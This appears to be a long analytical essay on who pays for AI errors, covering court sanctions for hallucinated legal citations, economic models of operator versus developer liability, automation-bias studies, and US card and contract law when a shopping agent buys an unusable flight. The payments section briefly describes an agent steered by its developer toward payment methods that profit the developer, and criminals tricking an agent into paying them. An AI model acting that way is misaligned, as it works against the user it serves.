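Courts punish evasion more heavily than the original mistake. The Fifth Circuit (2026), a federal appeals court, ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 because she had not verified a brief largely drafted by AI and was not forthcoming when the judges asked about it. The court added that she would probably have paid less had she been candid. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a lawyer over four invented cases and several unrelated violations. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) reports that a federal judge had told her to produce the four cases or explain why she could not. She filed 1,395 pages of case law that did not include them, and did not admit using AI until the judge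 questioned her at a hearing.

### The count and the usual penalty

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, keeps the most widely used list of such cases, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) gives his total as 2,334 cases worldwide in late November 2026. Most of the people involved represented themselves, but *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) counts more than 800 cases involving licensed lawyers. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by October.

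Penalties are usually modest. Vaquill (2026), a company that sells legal data, analysed Charlotin's file on 12 October and found 587 American entries involving lawyers. Only 158 recorded a sum of money, with a median of $3,000. The largest was $110,204.38, in an Oregon case where the judge described the deletion of fake citations as a coverup. These sums include both penalties and awards of the other side's legal fees. About a fifth of the 587 entries recorded a professional sanction, which can matter more than the money. In June 2026, for example, the federal appeals court for the western states fined two lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practising before it for six months.

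The number of cases may have peaked. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. The latest figures will probably rise as more decisions reach the database. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools. Invented cases are the easiest errors to notice. A database of fabrications would miss most of the errors Hicks describes from tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or relied on decisions that other courts had set aside.

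### Who receives the money and who else loses

A fine punishes the lawyer but does not compensate anyone. The $5,000 in *Mata* went to the court, so Avianca received none of it, though its lawyers had spent time searching for the nonexistent cases. Some courts order the lawyer to compensate the other side. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a New York lawyer ordered to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his use of AI. In Canada, a lawyer had to pay C$31,150 in costs to the Law Society of Ontario, the province's legal regulator. An expert quoted in Law Times' *Lawyer who used AI-fabricated citations hit with $31,150 in costs to LSO* (2026) called it the highest such figure in the country.

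Courts also have to divide liability within a legal team. A Delaware magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over one brief but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third, the local lawyer, had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. This outcome is close to several liability, unlike the joint penalty in *Mata*.

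The client can lose more than the lawyer. The New York judge had already imposed a sanction that ended the case, and the Texas lawyer's client lost a motion. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* concerns a filing with invented police testimony, in which the convicted client had the most at stake. The federal judge in Ohio declined to hold the client in contempt, but a client who is spared punishment still has to sue the lawyer for malpractice if the case suffers, and hope that the lawyer can pay. Other clients of the same Ohio lawyer won $625,000 from her over a roofing dispute unrelated to AI, and she still owed the money when the court suspended her.

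Clients of other professions may get a refund without suing. In 2025 Deloitte, an accounting and consulting firm, delivered a report on welfare compliance to the Australian government for about A$440,000. An academic noticed that it cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used a generative AI model, and agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee. The department said the report's recommendations had not changed, which may be why it accepted a partial refund. Deloitte, the deployer, had a reputation to protect and a contract with a large customer, whereas an opponent in a lawsuit has no contract with the lawyer who wastes its time.

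### Paid to check

The usual justification for holding the professional responsible is that the client pays for checking as part of the service. Clients hire a lawyer partly because they cannot tell a sound precedent from a bad one. The lawyer knows how to look up a case, signs the document, and decides whether to use AI.

The check is also cheap. Suppose a lawyer needs two minutes to look up each of the 30 citations in a brief, so that checking them all takes an hour and costs $300. If each citation has a 1% chance of being invented, there is a 26% chance that at least one is. If a fake citation wastes $3,000 of other people's time, the expected loss is about $780, so under Hand's test it is careless to skip the check. At a 0.3% chance per citation, the expected loss falls to about $260, which is less than the check costs. But software can check the citations for less. Hicks's employer,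 the non-profit Free Law Project, offers a free lookup page and a tool for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million in its database.

But such a lookup establishes only that a case exists. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument, and check whether a later court has overturned it. Sometimes only a lawyer who knows the client's situation would notice a weak argument. Making the professional pay is therefore most justified for fabricated citations, because the professional can prevent nearly all the harm at very little cost. For subtler mistakes, the lawyer's check costs more and misses more, and improving the model might be cheaper.

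Fines alone may not make lawyers check either. If opponents or judges notice one fake in ten and the fine is the median $3,000, a lawyer who skips the check in the example saves $300 of work and faces an expected fine of about $78. The threat of suspension and embarrassment has to supply the rest of the incentive.

### What the operator checks and what the developer builds

A rule that always makes the professional pay may leave the developer with little reason to improve the model. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) analyse this trade-off mathematically in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*. Their operator, who corresponds to the deployer, chooses between a safe option worth nothing and a risky one that brings a benefit *V*. Circumstances are bad with probability *q*, in which case the risky option also causes harm *H* to someone else and a reputational loss *d* to the operator.

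The operator can buy a recommendation from an AI system. The system's accuracy, *p*, is the probability that its information is sound and its recommendation is right. Otherwise the system is hallucinating, and its recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The operator can check a recommendation at a cost *k*. The check detects a hallucination with probability *m* and never raises a false alarm. An operator who finds a hallucination learns that the recommendation is worthless but still does not know the circumstances.

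If *V* = 10, *H* = 90, *d* = 10, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 1, the risky option without advice is worth 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −20, so a liable operator would refuse it. If the operator blindly follows an AI with an accuracy of 0.8, harm occurs when circumstances are bad, the AI is hallucinating and the coin falls the wrong way. The chance of this is 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 3%.

| At accuracy 0.8 | Follow without checking | Check first |
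|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 3% | 0.6% |
| Expected gain when circumstances are good | 6.30 | 5.74 |
| Expected net loss when they are bad | 2.70 | 0.54 |
| Expected cost of checking | 0 | 0.66 |
| Net value, before the price of the AI | 3.60 | 4.54 |

The gain falls slightly because the operator discards some recommendations that were right by luck. The cost of checking is 0.66 instead of 1 because only a recommendation to take the risk is worth checking, and the AI makes one 66% of the time.

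An operator who is liable for the harm bears every amount in this table, so he checks exactly when checking is worth its cost to everyone. Let *A* = *q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*, the expected loss from taking the risk without advice, which is 20 here. A liable operator checks when accuracy is between these two limits:

- lower limit: [(1 − *m*)*A* + *k*] / [(1 − *m*)*A* + *k* + 2(1 − *q*)(*V* − *k*)] = 5/17.6, or about 0.28
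- upper limit: [*mA* − *k*] / [*mA* − *k* + 2(1 − *q*)*k*] = 15/16.4, or about 0.91

Below the lower limit, he chooses the safe option because even a recommendation that passes the check is too weak to justify the risk. Above the upper limit, he follows the AI without checking because hallucinations are so rare.

But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy because, as with the shopping app, it cannot charge more for an improvement that buyers cannot see. Buyers understand this and expect only the baseline accuracy that freely available technology provides.

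If the developer is liable instead, the incentives reverse. The operator never checks, whatever the accuracy. He keeps the benefit of 10 and can lose only his reputation, which is also worth 10, so following the AI never leaves him worse off. At accuracy 0.8, he expects to gain 6.30 without checking and 5.08 with it. The developer now saves 0.135 in expected damages for each percentage point of accuracy it adds. This incentive is still slightly too small, because each extra point is worth 0.17 to everyone together and the developer ignores the operator's share.

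Reputation can change this result. If the reputational loss *d* were 50, the operator would check at accuracies between about 0.14 and 0.68 even though the developer paid for the harm. Lawyers who fear suspension may be in that position. De Chiara and colleagues also find cases in which developer liability makes an operator too cautious when he has a lot of reputation to lose. He knows he will not check once the developer is liable, so he avoids the AI altogether.

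### Passing liability on by checking

Under a third rule, the operator is liable unless he checks, and a check passes liability to the developer. This looks attractive because it gives both a reason to prevent harm. In the example, an operator who must also stop when he finds a hallucination checks at every accuracy up to about 0.94. That is somewhat too often, since above 0.91 the check costs more than it is worth, and below 0.28 the safe option would be better for everyone. The developer has a weaker reason to invest, because the operator's checks prevent four fifths of the harm it would otherwise pay for.

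To compare the rules, suppose that raising accuracy by an amount *x* costs the developer 67.5*x*². A fully liable developer then raises accuracy by 0.10, and a developer under the third rule raises it by 0.02. The table gives the total value after subtracting the cost of this investment.

| Baseline accuracy | Operator liable | Developer liable | Checking passes liability to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
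| 0.60 | 2.78 | 1.23 | 2.93 |
| 0.80 | 4.54 | 4.63 | 4.69 |
| 0.85 | 4.98 | 5.48 | 5.13 |

Of the first two rules, operator liability is better until the baseline reaches about 0.79, and developer liability is better after that. The exact point depends on the invented cost of improvement, and De Chiara and colleagues assume more realistically that improvement becomes harder as the baseline rises. But they prove that developer liability always becomes better before accuracy reaches the level at which a liable operator stops checking. Once nobody would check under either rule, operator liability has no advantage, while developer liability still encourages investment. A legislature that chose the right rule for the models of 2023 could therefore need a different one a few years later.

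The third rule does well in the table only because the court can see what the check found. Suppose a court can verify that the operator checked but not what he found. At accuracy 0.8, this operator would pay for the check, ignore any hallucination he found, and go ahead, leaving the developer liable. The chance of harm would stay at 3%. Before any improvement by the developer, the total value would be 3.60 − 0.66 = 2.94, which is lower than if he had not checked. Law firms could record what their checks found, but a lawyer who wanted to use a doubtful argument would have a reason to keep poor records.

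The model supports the courts' treatment of fabricated citations, at least for now. A citation lookup is much cheaper and more reliable than the check in the example. If it cost 0.05 and caught 99% of hallucinations, a liable operator would keep checking until accuracy reached about 0.996. Checking for errors that only a close reading can reveal might cost 3 and catch 50% of them. The operator would then check only when accuracy was between about 0.57 and 0.63, so operator liability would rarely achieve much. The argument for holding only the lawyer liable weakens as invented cases become rarer and subtler errors make up more of the total.

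### When the user trusts the tool too much

In De Chiara and colleagues' model, the operator knows how often the AI is wrong, even though he cannot see what the developer did to improve it. *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) drops the assumption that he knows the error rate. In its model, the AI predicts whether circumstances are good, and the user can make an effort to learn whether a risky decision would bring any benefit if they are. A doctor might use AI to decide whether a patient has cancer, then judge whether this patient would benefit from an aggressive treatment. The law makes the user pay for a share of any harm and the developer pay for the rest.

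If users judge accuracy correctly, it is best for them to bear all the liability. A user who pays for all the harm makes the right amount of effort and will pay more for a more accurate tool, so the developer earns back the value of its improvements. This result depends on users noticing when accuracy improves, as they do in Obidzinski and Oytana's model. De Chiara and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they assume that everyone can observe accuracy, but otherwise find that a developer facing no liability invests nothing. Independent testing of AI tools, if buyers could rely on it, would therefore strengthen the case for making professionals pay.

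This result no longer holds if the user overestimates the AI's accuracy. Suppose the AI is right 90% of the time but she believes it is right 95% of the time. A wrong decision does harm of 100, and when the AI is wrong, a closer look has a 50% chance of giving her a reason to stop. The closer look is worth 0.10 × 0.5 × 100 = 5, but she thinks it is worth 0.05 × 0.5 × 100 = 2.5, so she puts too little effort into checking. If she were liable for only half the harm, she would value the closer look at just 1.25, which would make the problem worse.

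Sharing liability can still help, but it does so by changing how accurate the developer makes the tool. If users overestimate how much each improvement is worth, the developer sells them more accuracy than is worth its cost. Making the developer pay for part of the harm leads it to choose a lower level, and users may then take more care because they trust the tool less. If users instead underestimate the value of improvements, the developer invests too little, and making it pay a share may or may not correct that. The second case is probably more relevant to very good tools, because nobody can believe that a tool is right more than 100% of the time, so perceived accuracy eventually has to rise more slowly than true accuracy. The model therefore shows that full user liability can be wrong, but not that sharing is generally better.

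### Do professionals overrate AI?

Obidzinski and Oytana collect mixed evidence on how much people rely on AI. Managers in a 2021 study relied too heavily on AI advice, whereas a 2023 experiment suggested that radiologists used AI predictions too little. Social workers who used a risk score in child protection cases showed no significant tendency either way.

Later experiments show how far bad advice can mislead trained people. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The most experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20%. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*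 (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI critically. Those given ChatGPT advice with errors planted in half of the cases scored about 73% on diagnosis, compared with 85% for those given advice without planted errors.

Neither experiment proves that professionals overestimate AI's accuracy, which is what matters for the model. Someone who knows a tool is right nine times out of ten will sensibly follow it in most cases, including some where it is wrong. To test for overestimation, researchers would have to ask professionals how accurate they think a tool is and compare their answers with its actual accuracy. The experimenters also planted errors much more often than a good tool would make them, so the doctors may have trusted the AI only as much as they reasonably would a good tool. Still, the large fall in accuracy among inexperienced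 radiologists suggests that users who cannot easily judge an AI's answer are poor candidates for sole liability.

The court cases do not settle the matter either, because a lawyer who files an invented case may have believed the tool was reliable, or may have known the risk and expected nobody to notice. Judge Castel found "conscious avoidance" in *Mata*, which is closer to the second explanation. Making the developer share the loss would not correct that behaviour, but detecting it more often would.

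### What the models leave out

Both models assume a single developer that sets its own price, so they cannot show whether competition would improve accuracy or whether liability would drive small developers out of the market. Both also assume that the victim can do nothing to prevent the harm. That assumption fits a patient under anaesthetic better than an opposing lawyer, who can also look up citations and is often the one who finds the fake.

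Both models also assume that the victim recovers the full harm from a party able to pay. Real victims often do not sue, and some users cannot pay, a problem the American bills of 2026 return to. Obidzinski and Oytana fix the decision rule in advance, so a user who distrusts a favourable prediction can reject it only if the payoffs give her a reason to. Neither model describes a driver whose attention fades after hours of uneventful supervision. Users in the models choose how much care to take, but the driver may fail to maintain the level of care chosen at the start of the journey.

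*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) recasts the operator as an expert with a client, such as a lawyer deciding whether to settle a case or take it to trial. This makes the lack of contracts more noticeable, because the client could in principle demand a record of every check, and the law firm could ask its AI supplier to cover part of any loss. The 2025 version leaves out such agreements, partly because courts may be unable to verify the check and partly because product liability law may forbid suppliers to limit their liability by contract. It also notes that some developers already warn users to verify the output. A lawyer who ignores such a warning would have trouble making the developer share the loss, even under a rule that allowed it.

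## Consumer or merchant: an AI agent buys the wrong thing

The lawyers whose filings cited invented cases could have checked the AI's work before signing it. A consumer who lets an AI agent shop for her gives up that chance, because the agent pays before she sees what it has bought. Under American law, the kind of card the agent used can determine whether she or the merchant pays for a bad purchase.

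Suppose a traveller tells an AI agent to book her a flight home from abroad that arrives by Friday, has at most one stop, includes a checked bag and costs no more than $1,300. The agent buys a $1,200 ticket that meets every instruction, but it leaves her one hour to clear customs, recheck her bag and reach another gate, which takes most passengers two hours. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide to such disputes, uses a similar ticket to illustrate how an agent can follow its user's instructions and still buy something useless. Assume the fare is non-refundable and the traveller notices the problem after any free cancellation period has ended.

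### Paying by debit card

The federal Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its rules, Regulation E, cover debit cards and other electronic payments from consumers' bank accounts. They cap a consumer's losses only when a transfer is unauthorized. Under *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, published by the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a transfer is unauthorized if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit from it.

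The definition excludes transfers by anyone the consumer has given an "access device", meaning a card, code or other means of reaching her account. The official interpretation gives the example of a family member or co-worker who exceeds their permission to use the card. The consumer is "fully liable" for those transfers unless she has already told the bank that this person may no longer make them. A traveller who gives her card details to an agent is in much the same position, so she bears the $1,200.

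The size of the agent's mistake makes no difference to who pays. In a hypothetical from Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, a user asks for running shoes under $100 and the agent buys a pair from Britain for £250. If the agent paid by debit card, the user would probably bear that loss too.

Arguing that software is not a person would not help her. Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organization, so the agent is not one, but a transfer is unauthorized only if a person other than the consumer initiated it. If the agent is her tool, she initiated the payment herself. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, she furnished her card details to that company.

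Goodwin considers the question of liability between a user and her bank largely settled in the bank's favour. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, is more cautious. It warns consumers of an "access device trap" but calls the rule's application to AI agents unclear. For an ordinary mistake like the ticket, the rule's wording supports Goodwin's view.

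Liability is less certain when a criminal is involved. Regulation E protects a consumer if someone obtained her card details from her by fraud, which should cover a fake shopping app. It may not cover a criminal who tricks a genuine agent into paying him, since he never obtained anything from the consumer. The equivalent interpretation for credit cards is broader because it also covers a person who "otherwise initiated the transaction" through fraud.

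### If a thief had bought the ticket

The traveller would lose much less if a thief had bought the same ticket. Under the eCFR's *§ 1005.6 Liability of consumer for unauthorized transfers*, she loses at most $50 if she reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft, and usually at most $500 if she reports it later. She bears the full loss from any further transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sends a statement showing the theft, if an earlier report would have prevented them. For credit cards, the CFPB's *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions* sets a $50 limit, and the cardholder owes nothing if the thief ordered online with only the card number.

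| Who bought the ticket | Most the traveller can lose under the federal rules |
|---|---|
| A thief with her debit card, if she reports the theft within two business days | $50 |
| A thief with her debit card, if she reports it later but within 60 days of the statement | $500 |
| A thief with her credit card | $50 |
| A thief who orders online with only her credit card number | $0 |
| Her agent, with her debit card | $1,200 |
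| Her agent, with her credit card | $1,200, unless she wins a dispute over the ticket or can cancel the sale |

The bank has to prove that a disputed payment was authorized, but a consumer who admits giving the agent her card details has already supplied most of that proof.

The rule on borrowed cards made sense for the cases its drafters had in mind. A consumer who lends her card to her brother can judge how reliable he is, and the bank doesn't know what they agreed. Without the rule, the siblings could buy a ticket together and then claim that he had exceeded his instructions. This reasoning fits an AI agent less well because the consumer knows far less about a language model than about her brother, though the bank still knows nothing about her instructions.

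The Consumer Bankers Association credits the caps with giving people the confidence to move from cash and cheques to electronic payments. Shoppers may also be slow to trust AI agents if they risk paying the full price of every mistake, so card companies have a commercial reason to promise more protection than the law requires.

### Authority to use a credit card

Under the Truth in Lending Act and its rules, Regulation Z, use of a credit card is unauthorized if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. State law determines whether the user had authority.

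An agent's actual authority comes from what the cardholder told it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier*, another law firm's guide, gives the example of an instruction to buy two tickets for a particular concert at up to $400 each. The traveller's agent had actual authority to buy a ticket home for up to $1,300.

Implied authority covers the choices an agent must make to carry out a task. Someone who asks for her regular groceries every Sunday leaves some details to the agent, and the traveller let it choose the airline and connection. But the traveller could argue that nobody implicitly authorises an agent to buy a ticket they cannot use.

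Even if she won that argument, the airline could rely on apparent authority, which depends on what an outsider could reasonably believe. The airline received a valid card number, the right passenger's name and an ordinary booking, so it had no reason to doubt that she wanted the ticket. The official interpretation of Regulation Z contains the same rule about family members and co-workers. An agent that exceeds its instructions is therefore unlikely to count as an unauthorized user of either type of card.

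### Disputing the ticket itself

If the traveller paid by credit card, she has a separate right to dispute the charge. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* defines billing errors to include charges for goods or services that the consumer did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. This covers deliveries that are late, in the wrong quantity or to the wrong place.

She has to write to the card issuer, the bank that gave her the card, within 60 days of the first statement that shows the charge. She does not have to contact the merchant first, and she may withhold the disputed amount while the issuer investigates. The issuer must decide within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days. If it misses the deadline, it generally has to credit her account even if there was no error.

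Her claim is weak on these facts. The airline agreed to carry her on two flights an hour apart, and it is ready to do so. She objects to the agreement the agent made, but the rule covers merchants that break their agreements. She would have a much better case if she had booked a three-hour connection and the airline had cut it to one hour.

She could argue that she never accepted the ticket, especially if she rejected it before travelling. But the rule refers to acceptance by the consumer or her "designee", and the airline would answer that the agent accepted the ticket for her. If she takes the first flight, she will find it hard to deny that she accepted the service, and the rule does not cover complaints about the quality of a service she has accepted.

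### How the merchant ends up paying

If the issuer credits the traveller, it can usually pass the loss on. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the issuer uses a chargeback to recover the money from the merchant's bank, which then takes it from the merchant. To keep the money in a dispute over authorization, the merchant needs evidence that the cardholder authorized the payment.

A merchant can lose a chargeback dispute that it would have won in court. Regulation Z allows a card issuer to credit the customer without investigating. An issuer that expects the chargeback to succeed can please its customer at little cost, so it has little reason to examine a doubtful claim closely.

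The merchant then has to decide whether the sale is worth defending. A shop that earns $60 in profit on a $1,200 sale needs 20 more such sales to recover the price of one item it refunds and cannot resell. Goodwin adds that merchants with many chargebacks risk penalties or the loss of their payment processor. A small merchant may therefore refund a customer who has no legal claim to keep its chargeback rate down.

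The same bad ticket therefore tends to cost the consumer $1,200 on a debit card but may cost the airline $1,200 on a credit card. Card networks' rules narrow the gap by adding chargeback rights that federal law does not provide. But the Consumer Bankers Association points out that an agent might choose how to pay, and that its developer might steer it towards a method that earns the developer more money. The agent could even choose a cryptocurrency system with no chargebacks, in which case the traveller would lose her right to dispute the charge without having seen the choice being made.

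### Undoing the sale: section 10

Both sets of card rules deal mainly with the payment. State contract law determines whether the traveller can cancel the sale. Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Proskauer explains that under the Act, two computer programs can form a binding contract even if no human has looked at the terms, and the person who uses a program is generally responsible for what it does.

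Section 10 makes an exception for some errors. As worded in the Arizona Legislature's *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, it applies when an individual makes an error while dealing with another person's "electronic agent", a term broad enough to include an ordinary checkout page. She may undo the transaction if the program gave her no chance to prevent or correct the error. She must also notify the other party promptly, take reasonable steps to return what she received, and not have used or benefited from it.

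Suppose a shopper means to order one lamp from a shop's chatbot but types 11, and the chatbot places the order without asking her to confirm it. She can send the lamps back and recover her money. If the chatbot had displayed the quantity and total price and waited for her approval, section 10 would not apply.

The shop cannot remove this right in its terms of sale. The Maine Legislature's *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of Change or Error* includes the model law's statement that the rule "may not be varied by agreement". According to the drafters' commentary, the rule gives businesses a reason to build safeguards, while its strict conditions prevent customers from getting something for nothing. A business that wants to avoid cancellations can add a confirmation screen, but it would have little reason to do so if it could add a clause to its terms instead.

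Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, treat section 10 as a powerful protection for people who use shopping agents. In their view, a customer can reverse a purchase if the agent gave her no way to prevent or correct the error, even if the provider's terms make her responsible for all mistakes. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* reads the Act similarly. If this reading is right, the traveller can cancel, because her agent bought the ticket without showing it to her.

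The rule's wording makes the traveller's case harder than they suggest. It covers only an individual's own error, and she made none unless failing to specify a minimum connection time counts. The drafters' commentary limits the rule to human error and leaves a program's mistakes mainly to the ordinary law of mistake.

The commentary also assumes that the program without a safeguard belongs to the other party to the sale. Here that program is the airline's booking page, which probably displayed the itinerary before taking payment. But only the agent saw it. The Consumer Bankers Association considers it unsettled whether showing information to an agent counts as showing it to the consumer. If it doesn't, a merchant with a good confirmation page could still face cancellations whenever customers send agents to use it.

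The traveller would also need to act well before departure. According to the commentary, a buyer cannot cancel if what she received has changed in value before she could return it, and an airline seat becomes worthless once the plane leaves. Stern and Greenwood themselves call the practical effect of these rules largely untested.

### The law of mistake

If section 10 does not apply, the traveller can turn to the general law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood list its conditions. She must have been mistaken about a basic assumption of the contract, the mistake must have harmed her materially, and she must not have borne the risk of it. In addition, either the other party must have had reason to know of the mistake or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable.

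In their example, an agent books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. If the agent left the French hotel a note mentioning the conference in Texas, the hotel might have had reason to know something was wrong. The traveller's airline may also have had reason to know if it offered the two flights as one itinerary, because it knew the connection time and probably knew how long customs takes at that airport. If the agent had combined tickets from two airlines, neither airline would have seen the connection.

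The risk condition is harder for her to satisfy, because a court might decide that anyone who lets an agent shop unsupervised accepts the risk that it will sometimes choose badly.

If state law lets her cancel, a credit card helps her get the money back without suing. Under Regulation Z, she may raise against the card issuer any claim she has against the merchant, except a tort claim, and withhold what she still owes for the purchase. She must first try in good faith to settle the dispute with the merchant. In most cases, the purchase must also exceed $50 and have taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. State law determines where an online purchase took place, which adds another uncertainty.

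### What the consumer knew

The traveller's best argument is that her instructions were sensible and she could not reasonably have done much more. As Goodwin observes, nobody can specify every contingency in advance, so she could take it for granted that the ticket had to be usable. She cannot inspect the agent or see whether it favours airlines that pay its provider a commission. Participants in a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium warned that consumers expect an agent to ask when instructions are unclear, and that agents at the time were not good at recognising when they lacked important information.

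But she also chose to delegate, and the agent saved her an evening of comparing flights. If other people pay for every mistake, she has less reason to write careful instructions.

Sometimes only the consumer has the information that would have prevented the error. In an example from the symposium, an agent buys more frozen food than a consumer can store because she never told it the size of her freezer. The supermarket could not have known the size, and the agent's provider could have found out only by having the agent ask. It is reasonable for her to bear the loss, or at least the cost of returning the food.

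The bad connection is different because the missing fact was about the airport. A traveller who has never been there may not know that she has to collect her bag, but the airline and the agent's provider could look up the procedure once and use it for thousands of passengers. Under a rule that put the loss on whoever could most easily have supplied the missing fact, the customer would pay for the frozen food but not for the ticket. But people would argue about which fact was missing, and settling those disputes can cost more than a $1,200 ticket.

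### What the merchant saw

The airline can answer that it sold exactly what the agent ordered. It did not choose the agent, never saw the traveller's instructions, and may not have known that software placed the order. Mondaq's *AI Agents Are Starting to Act Inside the Transaction* reports a similar complaint from Amazon, which argued that it could not distinguish an agent from the AI company Perplexity from a human user because the agent did not identify itself.

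A merchant that has to pay for errors it cannot see will raise its prices or keep agents out. Davis Wright Tremaine expects merchants to block many agents with their existing fraud controls if they have no reliable way to prove authorization. Blocking would hurt consumers whose agents work well. Large merchants may be able to pass the risk to the agent's provider by contract, but small merchants seldom have the bargaining power.

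The airline can still take some cheap precautions. It could mark tight connections in a form that software can read, or refuse to sell them to passengers with checked bags. It could also offer refunds, which can reduce the total loss as well as shift it. Suppose the traveller notices the problem three weeks before departure, when the airline could resell her seat for $1,100. Refunding her $1,200 fare would then cost the airline $100. If the airline refuses and she does not travel, she loses the $1,200 and the seat may fly empty.

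If she notices the mistake only at the gate, nobody can use the seat, and a refund would only move the $1,200 loss from her to the airline. The law would do more good by encouraging consumers to cancel quickly than by letting them dispute the charge two months later. Section 10 requires prompt notice, but a consumer can start a billing dispute after the flight has left.

### Buyer's remorse

Generous refunds would also attract claims from people who had simply changed their minds. Goodwin warns that a consumer who dislikes an agent's choice has a reason to describe her regret as a failure of acceptance or delivery. The consumer can also claim that the agent exceeded its authority, which is plausible when her instructions were vague.

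Suppose that out of every 100 travellers who book through agents, one receives an unusable ticket and three others regret their trips. If the airline cannot resell the seats, refunding only the unusable ticket costs it an average of $12 per booking, while refunding all four costs $48. The airline would recover much of this cost through higher fares, so travellers who kept their bookings would help pay for refunds to those who changed their minds.

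An objective test, such as whether most passengers can clear customs and recheck a bag in an hour, would prevent some of these false claims because it does not depend on what the traveller now says she wanted. Other purchases are harder to judge. In one of Proskauer's examples, a user asks for a hotel in New York City for a conference in lower Manhattan, and the agent chooses a cheaper one in Queens. The user may have been unhappy with the location from the start, or may have found a better hotel later.

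Better records would help to distinguish an agent's errors from a buyer's regret. Google's Agent Payments Protocol creates one signed record of the user's instructions and another of the purchase, as Davis Wright Tremaine explains. Comparing the two would prove that the agent that paid £250 for shoes exceeded the user's limit. But it would also show that the traveller's agent followed all her instructions, which would help the airline more than her.

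### The company that provides the agent

The provider decides how the agent interprets instructions, which connections it rejects by default and when it asks for approval, so the provider is often the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the error for the least money. The Consumer Bankers Association lists many kinds of error but doesn't estimate how often they occur, so the following figures are invented. Suppose an agent books 100,000 trips a year and 0.5% of the tickets have an impossible connection. At $1,200 each, those 500 tickets cost $600,000. Checking each connection against the airport's normal transfer time might cost the provider $50,000 a year and catch 90% of the bad tickets, which would avoid $540,000 of that cost.

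A traveller might need ten minutes to find out how transfers work at an unfamiliar airport. If her time is worth $20 an hour, that costs $3.33 per trip, or about $333,000 across all 100,000 trips. Once the provider has added its check, only 60 cents of expected loss per trip remains, so her own research is no longer worthwhile, as with the shopping app.

But the payment statutes do not settle what the provider owes its user, because they deal mainly with the consumer, her bank and the merchant. Goodwin expects courts to decide disputes with providers case by case, looking at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records survive. The outcome would also depend partly on the provider's terms of service. Proskauer notes that the terms of early AI agent devices generally disclaimed responsibility and required users to cover claims against the developer.

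A user could challenge such terms as unconscionable. Stern and Greenwood also suggest in *From Fine Print to Machine Code* that the provider might be the customer's legal agent, even though its software cannot be. A legal agent owes a fiduciary duty to act in the customer's best interests. That duty would be most useful against a provider that took a commission for recommending the airline. It is less clear that an honest mistake about customs would breach it.

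The traveller is unlikely to test any of these theories in court over $1,200. Participants in the symposium doubted that consumers would bring many small claims, partly because most online services use arbitration clauses that prevent customers from suing as a group. The party that could most cheaply have prevented the error may therefore pay nothing, while the consumer and the airline argue over who bears the loss.

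A provider could reduce the legal risk by asking for the user's approval before each purchase. Proskauer expects most developers to do this at first, but warns that users who come to trust their agents may approve purchases without checking them. Careful approval also takes time, and Goodwin acknowledges that constant requests would make the product less attractive.

If she taps "approve" without reading the request, she doesn't prevent the error and she weakens her legal position. Stern and Greenwood argue that a customer who had a chance to correct a purchase and didn't has arguably adopted it as her own. As a compromise, Goodwin would require approval only for riskier transactions, such as those involving unusual amounts or unfamiliar merchants. Requiring approval for a non-refundable $1,200 ticket would also be sensible.

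### Regulators and the European approach

In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal and most state regulators had issued no specific guidance on agent payments and had not indicated that they would soon. It thought new laws were unlikely in the short term and suggested that the industry consider private rules covering developers, merchants and banks. Banks have an interest in such rules because they could apply to AI companies that current payment law barely covers. But banks also expect to receive the complaints, since consumers are used to calling their bank when a payment goes wrong.

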